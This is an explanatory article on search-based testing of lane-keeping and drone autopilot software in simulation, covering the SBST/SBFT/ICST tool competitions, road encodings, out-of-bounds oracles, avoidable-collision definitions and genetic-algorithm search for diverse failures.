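# Search-based testing of self-driving cars and drones in simulation, and how failures and their diversity are measured

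## What it means to test driving and flight software by search

Search-based testing is a way of finding situations in which the software of a self-driving car or a drone fails. A program called the test generator creates a situation and runs the software through it in a simulator. It then measures how close the software came to failing and uses that number to choose the next situation. The situation is often a road of a certain shape for cars, and usually a layout of obstacles near the flight path for drones.

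Letting autonomous vehicles drive in the real world until something goes wrong is dangerous and expensive, according to Panichella, Gambi and colleagues (2021) in *SBST Tool Competition 2021*, so researchers work in simulation. Simulated tests are faster and cheaper, and they give the tester complete control over what happens. That control matters most for a search, because nobody can rebuild a real road between two runs. Khatiri, Panichella and Tonella (2024) report in *Simulation-based Testing of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles with Aerialist* that drone developers still rely largely on hand-written tests that they fly in the field, although earlier studies had found that good simulation can catch many drone bugs before the first real flight.

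Simulation has its own drawbacks. Runs are slow and need good hardware, and *ICST Tool Competition 2025* (Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues, 2025) names cost as the greatest limit on the use of simulators for testing. It adds that the same test can end differently between runs, and that simulated behaviour can differ from real behaviour (the "reality gap"). In an experiment in *Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks for Online Test Generation for Cyber Physical Systems* (Peltomäki, Spencer and Porres, 2022), a desktop PC tested about 340 short roads in two hours, or one every 21 seconds. A tester who has time for only a few hundred runs has good reason to choose them carefully.

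### The parts of a test

The *system under test* is the driving or flight software that the tester wants to make fail. In the best-studied case, it is a lane-keeping system, which must drive a car from the start of a road to its end without leaving the right-hand lane. The tester usually treats the system as a black box. Peltomäki and colleagues, for example, had no source code or design documents, only a simulator that took a road as input and returned a record of the drive.

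A *scenario* is the simulated situation that a test sets up. The lane-keeping scenarios are deliberately simple. Each has a flat, two-lane road across a green field on a sunny day, with no other traffic, and only the shape of the road varies. A scenario is a *valid test* if it obeys the rules of the task, so a failure on a road that no car could drive does not count.

The *oracle* is the rule for deciding from the simulation whether the system failed. A lane-keeping test fails if more than a set percentage of the car's body is outside its lane at any moment.

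An oracle gives only a pass or a fail, which is too coarse to guide a search. The car passes on most roads, and the oracle does not distinguish a car that stayed in the middle of its lane from one that had two wheels over the line. A *fitness function* turns each simulation into a number that the search tries to raise or lower. Peltomäki and colleagues define f(t) as the largest share of the car's body outside the lane at any moment of test t, and the test fails if f(t) > b, where b is the permitted share. Several other generators use the car's distance from the centre of its lane.

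The last ingredient is the *budget*, the time or the number of simulations that the generator may use.

### One lane-keeping test from start to finish

The generator begins by proposing a road. Peltomäki and colleagues represented a road as a list of five numbers, each giving the curvature of one 15-metre stretch. Zero means the stretch is straight, the sign gives the direction of the bend, and at the permitted extreme of 0.07 the road turns by about 60 degrees within the stretch. The road starts at the middle of the bottom edge of a map 200 metres square and heads straight up. The five numbers then fix the remaining points, and the competition software draws a smooth curve through them. Suppose the first proposed road bends slightly left, runs straight, then bends gently right.

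The software then checks whether each road is valid and rejects any that crosses itself, turns too sharply or leaves the map. A road can leave the map even when all its points lie inside, because the curve between two points may bulge over the edge. The share of valid roads depends heavily on how the generator represents them. Peltomäki and colleagues generated 5,000 roads by picking six random points on the map for each, and fewer than one in 200 was valid. When they used five random curvature values instead, about half were valid.

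If the road passes the check, the simulator puts the car at the first point and the system under test drives it to the last. The simulator logs the car's position throughout, and the generator computes the fitness from the log. Suppose the car stays within 40 centimetres of the centre of its lane on this first road. The test passes, and the generator stores the road with its fitness.

The generator now tightens the right-hand bend a little, checks the new road and simulates it. This time the car strays 90 centimetres. It still passes, but more narrowly, so the next change starts from the new road. If the distance had shrunk, the generator would have gone back to the old road and tried a different change. Over successive rounds the car strays further, until on one road it goes so far over the line that the oracle records a failure. The generator saves that road and continues until the budget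 runs out.

All this assumes that a small change to the road usually changes the score only slightly. This is true often enough to be useful, but the assumption can fail badly. Peltomäki and colleagues show two roads that look nearly the same and that a human would drive equally well. One scored 0.26 and the other 0.99, meaning that almost the whole car left its lane on the second road.

Random sampling follows the same procedure without the feedback, drawing each road independently of earlier results. Peltomäki and colleagues ran random sampling and two search tools for two hours each and repeated the experiment 20 times. On average, random sampling simulated 338 roads and found 8.7 failures. WOGAN, their own tool, simulated 254 and found 31.3, while Frenetic, an earlier tool, simulated 201 and found 21.5. About one in 39 random roads produced a failure, compared with one in eight for WOGAN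 and one in nine for Frenetic. The search tools ran fewer tests because they spend longer choosing each road and Frenetic's roads take longer to drive, but both found more than twice as many failures as random sampling.

The difference between search and random sampling is large enough to take seriously, but the evidence for a difference between the two search tools is weaker. WOGAN's developers ran the comparison themselves, had to adapt Frenetic to a newer simulator, and let the two tools build roads of different lengths.

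### Why a count of failures is not enough

Suppose a search finds that the car runs wide when a tight right-hand bend follows a long straight. The easiest way to find more failures is to keep that bend and vary the rest of the road, for example by making the straight five metres longer or adding a kink at the far end. Fifty such roads would count as fifty failures, but developers would learn only that the car enters this kind of bend too fast. A tool that found only five failures, on five quite different roads, may give them more to repair.

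The competition organisers make the same argument. Panichella and colleagues regard exposing the same issue repeatedly as a waste of computing time, and Biagiola, Peltomäki and colleagues (2023) say in *SBFT Tool Competition 2023* that similar failures do not help in judging a driving system.

The two aims conflict, because a generator can find more failures by staying close to those it already has. The experiment with WOGAN shows some sign of this. Peltomäki and colleagues described each failing road by its sequence of turning angles and measured the diversity of the set as the median distance between pairs. Random sampling scored 16.4 and WOGAN 11.5. Both built their roads from the same five curvature values, so their scores are fairly comparable. WOGAN found 3.6 times as many failures as random sampling, but they were more alike. Frenetic scored 16.9, but its roads have more points and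 are more varied by construction.

A diverse set of failures plausibly helps developers find the causes, though Peltomäki and colleagues present this as a hypothesis. They also call measuring diversity an open problem. Two roads can make the car fail in the same way or in different ways, whether or not their shapes are similar.

### The systems under test in the competitions

Researchers have learned much of what they know about comparing test generators from a series of tool competitions. The organisers run rival tools on the same system with the same budget, and run each tool several times because its results vary by chance. The competitions are held at an annual workshop on search-based software testing (SBST), renamed Search-Based and Fuzz Testing (SBFT) in 2023. The workshop had long run a contest for tools that test Java programs, and added one for self-driving cars in 2021.

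The road-generation contests all used BeamNG.tech, the research version of a commercial driving game. It models a vehicle as nodes joined by flexible beams, so the suspension and shifting load behave much as they would in a real car. The systems under test were two driving agents.

BeamNG.AI, which comes with the simulator, is a rule-based program that is given the geometry of the whole road before the drive starts. It plans a path that lets the car drive as close to the speed limit as it can while staying in the lane. Panichella and colleagues chose it partly because it needs no training and because a tester can make it drive more or less recklessly by changing its maximum speed.

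Dave-2 is a neural network, with three convolutional and five fully connected layers, that turns each image from the car's camera into a steering angle. It needs no prior knowledge of the road (Klikovits, Riccio and colleagues, 2022, *Does Road Diversity Really Matter in Testing Automated Driving Systems?*). It learned by imitating BeamNG.AI, which the organisers used a script to force along the centre of the lane. They paired the camera images with the steering angles and discarded every pair in which the car had left the lane, so the training data contained only good driving.

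BeamNG.AI is given every bend in advance, so its failures must come from its planning or from the physics of a car at speed. Dave-2 can also fail by misreading an image. Dave-2 is closer to the lane keepers in real cars, which never have perfect information about the road ahead.

The drone contests test PX4, an open-source autopilot widely used in industry, together with a module that detects obstacles and steers around them. PX4 is convenient to test because it communicates with a simulated drone in the same way as with a real one. The contest software builds on Aerialist, a test bench by Khatiri, Panichella and Tonella. Aerialist sets up the simulated world, builds and configures the flight software, sends the commands, monitors the flight and saves the log. A test is a text file that lists the drone's settings, the surroundings, the commands and, optionally, the expected flight.

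*SBFT Tool Competition 2024* (Khatiri, Saurabh and colleagues, 2024) describes the first drone contest, in which the organisers fixed the drone and its mission, and a test generator could only place obstacles, up to four boxes per test. The search loop is the same as in the road example, but the fitness function is typically the smallest distance between the drone and an obstacle, which the search tries to reduce. The search can be slow. To try out Aerialist, its developers ran a search that moved one obstacle step by step through about 50 positions. They flew each position ten times, because identical tests can end differently, and repeated the whole search ten times. The 5,000 flights took two days on a computing cluster.

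### The competitions from 2021 to 2026

| Edition | Task | System under test | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBST 2021, cars | generate roads | BeamNG.AI | number of failures; sparseness, or how far apart the failing road sections lie |
| SBST 2022, cars | generate roads | BeamNG.AI, Dave-2 | coverage of a two-feature map of failures, combined with speed of generation and share of valid roads |
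| SBFT 2023, cars | generate roads | BeamNG.AI, Dave-2 | coverage of a four-feature map |
| SBFT 2024, cars | generate roads | BeamNG.AI, Dave-2 | the same map, plus coverage and entropy over clusters of failures |
| SBFT 2024, drones | place obstacles | PX4 with obstacle avoidance | smallest distance to an obstacle, with a penalty for near-identical flights |
| ICST and SBFT 2025, cars | select tests likely to fail | recorded simulations | comparison with random selection; at ICST, failures per selected test, simulation time per failure and variety of curvature |
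| ICST and SBFT 2026, cars | put tests in order | recorded simulations | how early in the order the failures come |
| ICST and SBFT 2025 and 2026, drones | place obstacles | PX4 with obstacle avoidance | failing and diverse tests, under formulas that may change between editions |

The measures for road generators changed every year. Gambi, Jahangirova and colleagues (2022), in *SBST Tool Competition 2022*, stopped using plain distances between roads because these do not capture how the agent drives, and instead sorted failures by features of the road and the steering. Biagiola and Klikovits (2024), in *SBFT Tool Competition 2024*, added clustering. Three road generators entered that edition, half as many as the year before, a drop which Biagiola and Klikovits attribute to the new drone contest.

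Since 2025, the workshop has organised both contests jointly with ICST, the International Conference on Software Testing, Verification and Validation. For 2026, ICST lets drone teams choose between the two venues and ranks the teams at each venue separately.

The car contest changed its task at the same time. A tool now receives existing roads and has to pick out those on which the car will fail, rather than generating roads itself. *SBFT Tool Competition 2025* (Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues, 2025) describes the same task at the workshop. The roads at ICST came from SensoDat, a dataset of 32,580 tests with known outcomes, all generated by Frenetic, FreneticV and AmbieGen, three tools from the earlier contests. Because the outcomes are already recorded, the organisers can score a tool without running new simulations.

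In 2026 the competition task became ordering tests so that failing ones run early. *SBFT Tool Competition 2026* (Aryan, Birchler and colleagues, 2026) and *ICST Tool Competition 2026* (Aryan, Starace and colleagues, 2026) score an order by the average percentage of faults detected (APFD). For n tests of which m fail, APFD is 1 − (sum of the positions of the failing tests)/(n × m) + 1/(2n). If two tests out of ten fail, putting them first scores 0.9 and putting them last scores 0.1. A second version uses simulation time instead of positions, since some roads take much longer to drive than others.

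Selecting and ordering tests helps a team that already has a large test suite, but it does not measure how well a tool finds new failures. The reference figures for road generators are still those from 2021 to 2024. Road generation did not return in 2026, when SBFT's *Tool Competitions* consisted of contests for ordering car tests, testing drones and testing web interfaces. The organisers of the car contest have announced plans for new measures, obstacles such as trees and buildings, and environmental factors in later editions.

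## Defining the scenario and the failure

Before running any simulations, the tester chooses how to encode a scenario and what counts as a failure. The encoding is the list of numbers that describes the scenario and that the search may change, so the search cannot find a failure that the encoding cannot express. The oracle records a failure according to a rule that usually contains a threshold. Changing this threshold can turn most of a tool's failures into passes, even when the car drives exactly as before.

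### Encoding a road

In the lane-keeping contests, the software connects a road's points with cubic splines, which are third-degree curves that join smoothly. The resulting curve is the centre line of the road, with one lane on either side.

A valid road must not cross itself, turn too sharply or leave the map. Panichella and colleagues count a turn as too sharp if a car would have to enter the opposite lane to take it.

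The curve can bulge over the edge of the map even when the points that define it lie inside. Suppose four consecutive points lie 150, 195, 195 and 150 metres from the left edge, so that the road approaches the right-hand edge, runs beside it and turns back. The curve is still moving outwards when it reaches the first point at 195, because it cannot change direction abruptly. A natural cubic spline through these values, with the points evenly spaced along the curve, peaks at 201.75 metres, outside the map. The outer edge of the road is a lane's width further out.

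Most generators search over a different description of the road and convert it to points at the end. Moving one point changes the bend there and at the neighbouring points, and any of these bends may become too sharp. This helps explain why so few roads drawn through random points were valid in the experiment with WOGAN.

Frenetic, one of the 2021 entrants, describes roads using Frenet frames, pairs of axes that move along the curve, one pointing forwards and the other sideways. The curvature at each distance from the start determines the road's shape. Raising one curvature value tightens a bend but also rotates the road after it, so a change near the start can push the far end off the map. If all stretches have the same length, a list of curvatures is equivalent to a list of angles, because each angle is the curvature times the length.

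The other 2021 entrants encoded roads differently. A Bézier curve bends towards its inner control points without passing through them, so it suits broad, smooth changes better than a tight bend at an exact spot. A Catmull-Rom spline passes through its control points, and each segment depends only on the four nearest, so moving one point changes only the nearby road. Swat builds roads from straights and turns. It picks each piece at random, with probabilities that depend on the previous piece (a Markov chain), then shifts and rotates it into place.

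| Tool (2021) | Encoding | Easy to change | Invalid roads in the five-hour runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frenetic | curvature in Frenet frames | the tightness of one bend | 28% |
| GABExploit, GABExplore | Bézier curves | the sweep of a long stretch | 9%, 11% |
| Deeper | Catmull-Rom splines | the road around one point | 10% |
| Swat | sequence of segments | which piece comes next | 4% |

The percentages follow from the average counts that Panichella and colleagues report, and the encoding only partly explains them. Frenetic and Deeper both search for roads that carry the car far from the centre of its lane, which favours sharp bends, whereas Swat does not search at all. A year later, two tools, AdaFrenetic and FreneticV, extended Frenetic. *SBST Tool Competition 2022* reports that, in tests of BeamNG.AI, about 82% of AdaFrenetic's roads were invalid, compared with 0.2% of FreneticV's. How a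 tool alters and filters its roads evidently matters at least as much as how it encodes them.

### When the car has left its lane

Panichella and colleagues wanted roads that make the car drive off the road, enter the opposite lane or stop in the middle of the road. Their oracle measures only the share of the car outside its lane, so it doesn't record a failure when the car stops inside its lane. A failure under this oracle is usually called an out-of-bounds (OOB) failure, and the permitted share is the OOB tolerance, with a higher tolerance making the oracle more lenient.

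For example, a car 1.8 metres wide might drift over the lane line while driving parallel to it. At the worst moment, 30% of its body is outside the lane, so it is 54 centimetres over the line. The test fails with a tolerance of 0.10, because 0.30 exceeds it, but passes with a tolerance of 0.85. The table adds four more drives. The largest shares outside the lane for the five drives are 5%, 30%, 60%, 90% and 97%.

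| Tolerance | Distance over the line at which a failure begins | Verdict on the 30% drive | Failures among the five drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 18 cm | fail | 4 |
| 0.50 | 90 cm | pass | 3 |
| 0.85 | 1.53 m | pass | 2 |
| 0.95 | 1.71 m | pass | 1 |

The competitions used both ends of this range. In 2021 the organisers ran BeamNG.AI with a tolerance of 0.95 in one setup and 0.85 in the other. At 0.85, a car can put four-fifths of its width into the oncoming lane and still pass the test. In 2022 they kept 0.85 for BeamNG.AI but chose 0.10 for Dave-2, a neural network that steers from camera images. Dave-2 drove at up to 35 km/h and BeamNG.AI at up to 70 km/h. A slower car is harder to force out of its lane, so the organisers made the oracle more sensitive to compensate, as they explain in *SBST Tool Competition 2022*.

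The compensation was far from complete. The most productive tools found hundreds of failures per run for BeamNG.AI but a few dozen at most for Dave-2. These counts do not show that Dave-2 is the safer driver, because the speed, the tolerance and the agent all changed together. The 2021 setups do not isolate the effect of the tolerance either, because the setup with a tolerance of 0.95 also removed the speed limit and raised the budget from two hours to five. Comparing two generators on the same agent under the same setup avoids this problem.

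Neither a high nor a low tolerance is clearly right. A tolerance of 0.85 restricts the results to gross, indisputable failures, but excludes a car that is halfway into oncoming traffic. A tolerance of 0.10 includes cars that merely clip the line in a bend. The choice also affects which pairs of roads look interesting. Of the two nearly identical roads described earlier, with scores of 0.26 and 0.99, only the second counts as a failure at 0.85, while both do at 0.10.

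An evaluator can avoid relying on a single tolerance by recording the largest share of the car outside the lane during each drive, then counting the failures at several tolerances. This requires no new simulations, provided the simulator did not stop each drive at the first failure. If the ranking of the tools changes between tolerances of 0.10 and 0.85, the evaluator should report the change.

### Boxes in the path of a drone

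Each box in a drone test has a length, width, height, position and rotation angle. *Model-Based UAV Test Case Generation* (Shrinah and Bennett, 2025) gives the limit for 2025 as three boxes per test, down from four in 2024. The 2024 rules, set by Khatiri, Saurabh and colleagues, require every box to stand on the ground inside a given rectangle without overlapping another box. Each box must also be taller than the drone's flight height of 10 metres, because the drone could fly over a lower one.

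If the boxes stand on the ground and rise above the drone, only five numbers per box matter: two horizontal dimensions, two coordinates and the angle. The search then covers 20 numbers for a test with four boxes and ten for a test with two. *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (Shrinah, Bennett and Eder, 2026) uses two boxes in a placement area of 70 by 40 metres.

They also generate boxes in coordinates relative to one leg of the flight, so the same layout can be reused on a leg that points in another direction. The drone may respond differently there because it arrives at a different speed or heading. To create training data, they describe layouts by features such as the width of the passage between the boxes and how far a box intrudes into the flight path. Their program picks a category for each feature and then draws exact values within it. This controls the properties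 that make a layout hard more directly than raw coordinates do.

A layout must also leave the drone a way through. Khatiri, Saurabh and colleagues reject a test, such as a long wall across the path, if the drone cannot complete its mission without a safety violation, which means coming closer than 1.5 metres to an obstacle at any point in the flight. The drone therefore needs a gap of at least 3 metres to pass between two boxes. If the threshold were raised to 2 metres, it would need 4 metres, and a layout whose only opening is 3.5 metres wide would become invalid.

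The 1.5-metre figure comes from Khatiri, Panichella and Tonella (2023), in *Simulation-based Test Case Generation for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*. According to Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues (2025), in *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety*, it reflects the size of the drone in that work, so a tester with a much larger or smaller drone has no reason to keep the same number. The margin is needed because even a drone that avoids contact may crash if it passes too close and the wind changes suddenly. The competition formulas give more points for closer approaches, but the line between safe and unsafe remains at 1.5 metres.

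When Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues examined simulated flights by hand, they found a fixed distance too crude. They labelled a flight unsafe if the drone came within 1 metre of an obstacle, or if it came within 1 to 3 metres on a path that suggested a high risk of collision. Three of the researchers labelled each flight independently, and the majority decided. A drone that flies smoothly past a single box at 1.3 metres fails the competition test but can be labelled safe, while one that squeezes between two boxes with 2 metres to spare passes but can be labelled unsafe. The hand labels are probably closer to a drone engineer's judgement, but a search that runs hundreds of simulations needs a criterion that software can compute.

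Hesitant flying is another possible sign of failure. The same researchers found inconsistent steering commands before 64% to 89% of unsafe states, depending on the dataset, but only 50% to 74% of these uncertain decisions led to an unsafe state. An oracle based on hesitation alone would therefore miss some dangerous flights and flag many harmless ones.

### Scenarios with other traffic

Other vehicles add many more numbers to a scenario because they move. *Safety Reference Benchmarks with Avoidability Criteria for Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tran, Riviere and colleagues, 2026) defines a traffic scenario as the starting state of the tested car, its destination, a set of other road users, a trajectory for each of them, and settings such as the speed limit. A trajectory gives a position, orientation, velocity and acceleration for every moment. These are far too many values to vary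 freely, so a tester usually fixes the kind of manoeuvre and varies only a few numbers.

In one scenario, an oncoming car makes a U-turn across the tested car's path. The turning car keeps its steering at full lock. With a wheelbase of 2.5 metres and an average wheel angle of 30 degrees, its turning radius is 2.5/sin 30° = 5 metres. The remaining parameters are the speed of each car, the distance between them when the turn begins, and the tested car's lane.

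*PAFOT* (2024) uses a coarser encoding. It places the other vehicles in a grid of nine positions around the tested car, and a genetic algorithm changes the actions that move them between positions. The grid makes it easy to keep traffic close to the car, where it can cause failures. The U-turn encoding is better for finding exactly how late a manoeuvre can begin before it causes a crash.

The simplest oracle for traffic counts any collision as a failure. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a review of the field, cites work that treats every collision as critical, whatever its cause. This rule depends on the simulator to detect collisions, and *ICSFuzz* (2024) shows that the collision detectors in driving simulators can miss some, in which case the oracle passes a car that has crashed.

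A collision oracle also does not detect near misses. Time to collision (TTC) is the time until two vehicles would collide if both kept their current velocities. For a car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second, TTC is 2 seconds. Tran and colleagues compute TTC at every step of the simulation and keep the smallest value to measure the safety margin.

The number of failures would depend heavily on the time-to-collision (TTC) threshold. In one study, Autoware, an open-source driving system in commercial use, made 30 U-turn runs at 20 to 40 km/h in the lane nearest the oncoming traffic. It never collided, and its smallest TTC in each run was between 0.89 and 1.49 seconds. Counting only collisions as failures gives none, counting any run with a TTC below 1 second gives seven, and raising the limit to 1.5 seconds gives all 30. A TTC limit would also miss a car following two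 metres behind another at exactly the same speed, because the gap is not closing and so there is no finite TTC.

Close approaches are rare among possible scenarios, which makes them hard to find. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) addresses this with a search that first looks for conflicts, such as two paths that merge, and then tries to turn them into collisions. A conflict is a much weaker event than a collision and is used only to guide the search.

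A third kind of oracle checks whether the car obeys traffic rules. The 2021 review describes searches based on RSS (Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a formal set of rules for safe distances and proper responses) and on rulebooks, which rank rules by importance. Under such an oracle, a car that follows another at a distance of two metres fails even without a collision, while a car that obeys every rule can pass even if another vehicle hits it.

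### Collisions that the car could have avoided

A crash tells us little about the software under test if an oncoming car swerved across the line half a second before impact. A search that rewards collisions will produce many such cases, because an aggressive enough vehicle can hit almost anyone. The tester needs a way to exclude them, as the drone contest does when it rejects layouts that leave the drone no way through.

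*Generating Avoidable Collision Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Calò, Arcaini and colleagues, 2020) defines avoidable collisions in a way that needs no expert judgement. A collision is avoidable if the same driving system, with different settings, avoids it in the same scenario. The settings here are weights that determine how heavily the path planner penalises things such as hard acceleration or a dangerous situation.

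One study compared two ways of searching for avoidable collisions. The sequential method finds a collision first and then looks for settings that prevent it, while the combined method looks for both at the same time. The combined method found more avoidable collisions, even where the sequential method found none. The sequential method tends to settle on crashes so severe that no settings could prevent them.

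If changing the settings prevents the collision, that is good evidence that it was avoidable. A failed search is much weaker evidence that it was unavoidable, because the search may have missed settings that work. Tran and colleagues object more fundamentally that the crash may come from faulty logic in the planner, or from perception or control, in which case no choice of weights will prevent it. Under this definition, crashes caused by the defects that most need repair would count as unavoidable. The definition also does not transfer easily to other systems, because it is tied to the design of one planner.

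Their own definition replaces the reconfigured system with a careful human driver, following a model from the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association. A collision is avoidable if this driver would not have crashed. In the U-turn scenario, the driver notices the danger when the other car first enters the tested car's side of the road. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to apply the brake, and deceleration then rises to 7.6 m/s² over 0.6 seconds. With these values, after the driver notices the danger, the car needs about 10 metres to stop from 20 km/h and about 24 metres from 40 km/h.

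The model produces a sharp boundary between avoidable and unavoidable crashes. With the tested car at 20 km/h in the second lane and the other car at 10 km/h, the careful driver crashes if the U-turn starts 15 metres away and avoids the crash if it starts 16 metres away. The careful driver only brakes, so some crashes that the model classes as unavoidable may be avoidable by steering.

Tran and colleagues then tested Autoware, a version of Autoware with an added emergency brake, and six neural-network drivers on scenarios where a collision was barely avoidable. They repeated each scenario three times, and the systems crashed in 176 of 426 runs. In every scenario, at least one system avoided a crash, which supports the claim that the collisions were avoidable in practice as well as in theory. Autoware crashed in nine of 30 U-turn runs at 20 to 40 km/h in the second lane, but in none with the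 emergency brake.

*Teach-to-Crash* (2026) uses a quicker rule. A collision counts as avoidable if, at any of the moments examined before impact, the car had at least 5 metres of space to the side or more than v²/(2a) + 1.5 metres ahead, where v is its speed and a is 6.5 m/s². At 50 km/h the required space ahead is about 16 metres, compared with about 33 for the careful driver, because the formula leaves out reaction time. The rule is therefore stricter about braking, and some crashes count as the software's fault even though a careful human could not have prevented them by braking. That may be fair, since a computer can react faster than a person, but rates under the two definitions are not comparable.

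Other methods examine the car's alternatives more directly. *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Ghodsi, Hari and colleagues) works out which safe paths remain from different starting times in a scenario. If a safe path still exists shortly before the crash, the car could have avoided the crash. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2020) separates avoidable from unavoidable crashes to isolate defects in the planner.

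Excluding unavoidable collisions can greatly reduce a tool's apparent success. In one *Teach-to-Crash* setup, only 40% of the collisions the tool found were avoidable when the CARLA simulator's autopilot was driving, compared with 84% when a learned controller was driving.

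## Searching with feedback from the simulator

After each simulation, the generator chooses the next test. The search described earlier keeps a single road and changes it a little at a time, while most competition tools keep many tests at once or build a test up in stages. What a tool maximises determines how quickly it finds its first failure. Whether later failures differ from the first depends mostly on how the tool chooses the tests it builds on.

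### One generation of a genetic algorithm

A genetic algorithm works on a set of tests called the population. In each round, or generation, it picks good tests as parents, combines parts of them (crossover), makes small random changes (mutation), checks that the new tests are valid, and simulates them. The best tests form the next population.

This example uses four roads in the curvature encoding described earlier, each with five 15-metre stretches and a curvature limit of 0.07. Positive values mean the road bends left. The fitness, invented here, is the greatest distance between the centre of the car and the centre of its lane. In a lane 4 metres wide, a car 1.8 metres wide touches the line when its centre is 1.1 metres from the lane's centre. With an OOB tolerance of 0.85, the test fails when that distance exceeds 2.63 metres.

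| Road | Curvature of the five stretches | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0.02, 0, −0.05, 0 | 1.1 m |
| B | 0.03, 0.03, 0, 0, −0.02 | 0.4 m |
| C | 0, 0, 0.06, 0.01, 0 | 0.9 m |
| D | −0.02, 0, 0.02, 0, 0.02 | 0.3 m |

To select a parent, the algorithm draws two roads at random and keeps the fitter one. Suppose it draws A and D, then B and C. The parents are A and C.

Crossover cuts both parents at the same place and swaps the ends. With a cut after the third stretch, the first child takes the start of C and the end of A: 0, 0, 0.06, −0.05, 0. It has a sharp left bend followed immediately by a sharp right bend. The second child takes the start of A and the end of C: 0, 0.02, 0, 0.01, 0. It is almost straight because both sharp bends went to the first child.

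Mutation then changes one value in each child. In the first child, the last value drops from 0 to −0.04, so the right-hand bend continues to the end of the road. In the second, the 0.02 becomes 0.09.

The validity check rejects the second child because 0.09 is above the limit. The algorithm mutates it again and gets 0.05, which is allowed. The first child turns 52 degrees left, then 43 and 34 degrees right. It always heads up the map, so it cannot cross itself. It starts in the middle of the bottom edge and, at 75 metres, is too short to reach any other edge.

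The simulator now runs both children. Suppose the car strays 2.7 metres on the first, which is a failure, and 0.7 metres on the second. The algorithm keeps the best four of the six roads: the first child, A, C and the second child.

The search found a failure in this generation but lost B and D, the only roads with a bend in the first stretch. All four survivors start with a straight, so crossover can no longer produce a road that starts with a bend, and only a chance mutation can reintroduce one. The failing road wins every draw in which it appears. It appears in half of the possible pairs, so on average it is a parent in three out of four matings. Within a few generations, most of the population will probably contain its double bend.

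Some tools discard invalid children, while others mutate again, as in the example. *AdaFrenetic at the SBST 2022 Tool Competition* (2022) describes a version of Frenetic that adjusts the road's points to produce fewer invalid tests, though most of its roads for BeamNG.AI were still invalid.

### One objective: Frenetic

Frenetic is a genetic algorithm with a single objective, the distance between the car and the centre of its lane. According to Panichella and colleagues, it supplements the standard operators with a mechanism that promotes different roads. In 2021 it was one of the two most productive tools and its failures were the most diverse, so a search can be both productive and diverse in the failures it finds.

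The distance from the lane centre is a convenient fitness measure because it changes even while the car stays in its lane. The share of the car outside the lane is zero on every road that the car drives cleanly, so it cannot guide a search until the car first crosses the line. Blattner, Kehrer and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity-guided Search Exploration for Self-driving Cars Test Generation through Frenet Space Encoding*, object that the distance can reward good driving, since a skilled driver moves to the outside of the lane before a bend to take it on a wider curve. In the example above, the car could move up to 1.1 metres from the centre to do this without touching the line. The objection matters most early in a search, when all the scores are low. It does not apply to a car 2.7 metres from the centre, which is plainly not taking a better line.

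Their own tool, Frenilla, replaces the distance with a neural network's prediction of how likely the car is to leave the lane at each point. In each generation, it first keeps the 3,000 roads with the highest predicted risk. To avoid copies, it then narrows these to the 2,000 whose curvature values have the greatest median distance from those of the other roads. It also prevents roads closer than 0.2 to another road from reproducing. Because the risk filter comes first, an unusual road survives only if its predicted risk is also high.

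Most of the roads that Frenilla generated were near-copies of roads from earlier simulations, which shows a gap in this kind of protection. Frenilla compares its generated roads with each other, but not with the 12,561 road segments from those simulations on which its network was trained. On average, a generated road was only 0.15 from the nearest training example, closer than Frenilla's own limit for duplicates. Only about 300 of the 1,174 roads were further than 0.2 from every training example.

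### Staying near a failure or starting again

After finding a failure, a search can exploit it by trying similar tests, or explore by trying tests in areas where it has little data. Exploration takes more testing per failure but is the only way to find other kinds of failure.

GA-Bézier, a genetic algorithm that evolves the control points of Bézier curves, has two versions, one favoring exploitation and the other exploration. In the contest, GABExploit started from a random population and kept evolving it until the budget ran out. GABExplore discarded its population after every failure and started again with new random roads. Both searched for roads that would take the car as far out of its lane as possible.

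In the earlier *Automatic Generation of Challenging Road Networks for ALKS Testing* (2021), Klück, Klampfl and Wotawa ran both strategies four times for 5,000 seconds each. They used the discrete Fréchet distance to measure how different the failing roads were. If two cars joined by a rope drove along two roads, with each car free to choose its speed, this distance would be roughly the length of the shortest rope that would let both reach the end.

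| Strategy | Budget per run | Failures per run | Average distance between failing roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| continue after a failure | 5,000 s | 13 to 47 | 2.2 to 8.2 |
| restart after a failure | 5,000 s | 1 to 3 | 84 to 120 |
| restart, preferring valid roads | 10,000 s | 4 to 6 | 59 to 74 |

Failing roads only a few metres apart on a map 200 metres across are nearly identical. The continuing search found about 30 failures per run, but most runs seem to have contained only one or two distinct failures.

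The restarting search found eight failures in 20,000 seconds, or one every 42 minutes. That is roughly how long it takes to find a failure from scratch. Exploitation is appealing because, after the first failure, the rest take little time to find. Each restart also takes a fixed amount of time, because the algorithm must simulate a whole new population before it can select anything. With 25 roads at about 14 seconds each, this takes six minutes, or 7% of the budget.

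The third strategy tries to make the search more efficient by favouring valid roads in the new population. It had twice the time to reach its much better result in the table, and it needed about 33 minutes per failure instead of 42. It also used a smaller population and only two runs, so the evidence for an improvement is weak.

The contest results were similar. In the five-hour runs, GABExploit averaged 45 failures and GABExplore three, though GABExplore's were about twice as far apart under the contest's measure. *GABezier at the SBST 2021 Tool Competition* (Klück, Klampfl and Wotawa, 2021) also lists the individual runs, which show that both strategies can find no failures at all. GABExploit found 126 failures in one two-hour run and none in two others. It depends on a single starting population, so an unlucky start can waste the whole run. GABExplore found no failures in five of its ten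 two-hour runs, one of which had repeated errors. It restarts only after finding a failure, so restarting doesn't help a run that never finds one. A tool could avoid this by also restarting when its best score has stopped improving.

### Two objectives: Deeper

A tester may want more than one thing from a test. Deeper tries to maximise the car's distance from the lane centre and minimise the length of the road. Short roads take less time to simulate, and a failure on a short road is easier to trace to a particular bend.

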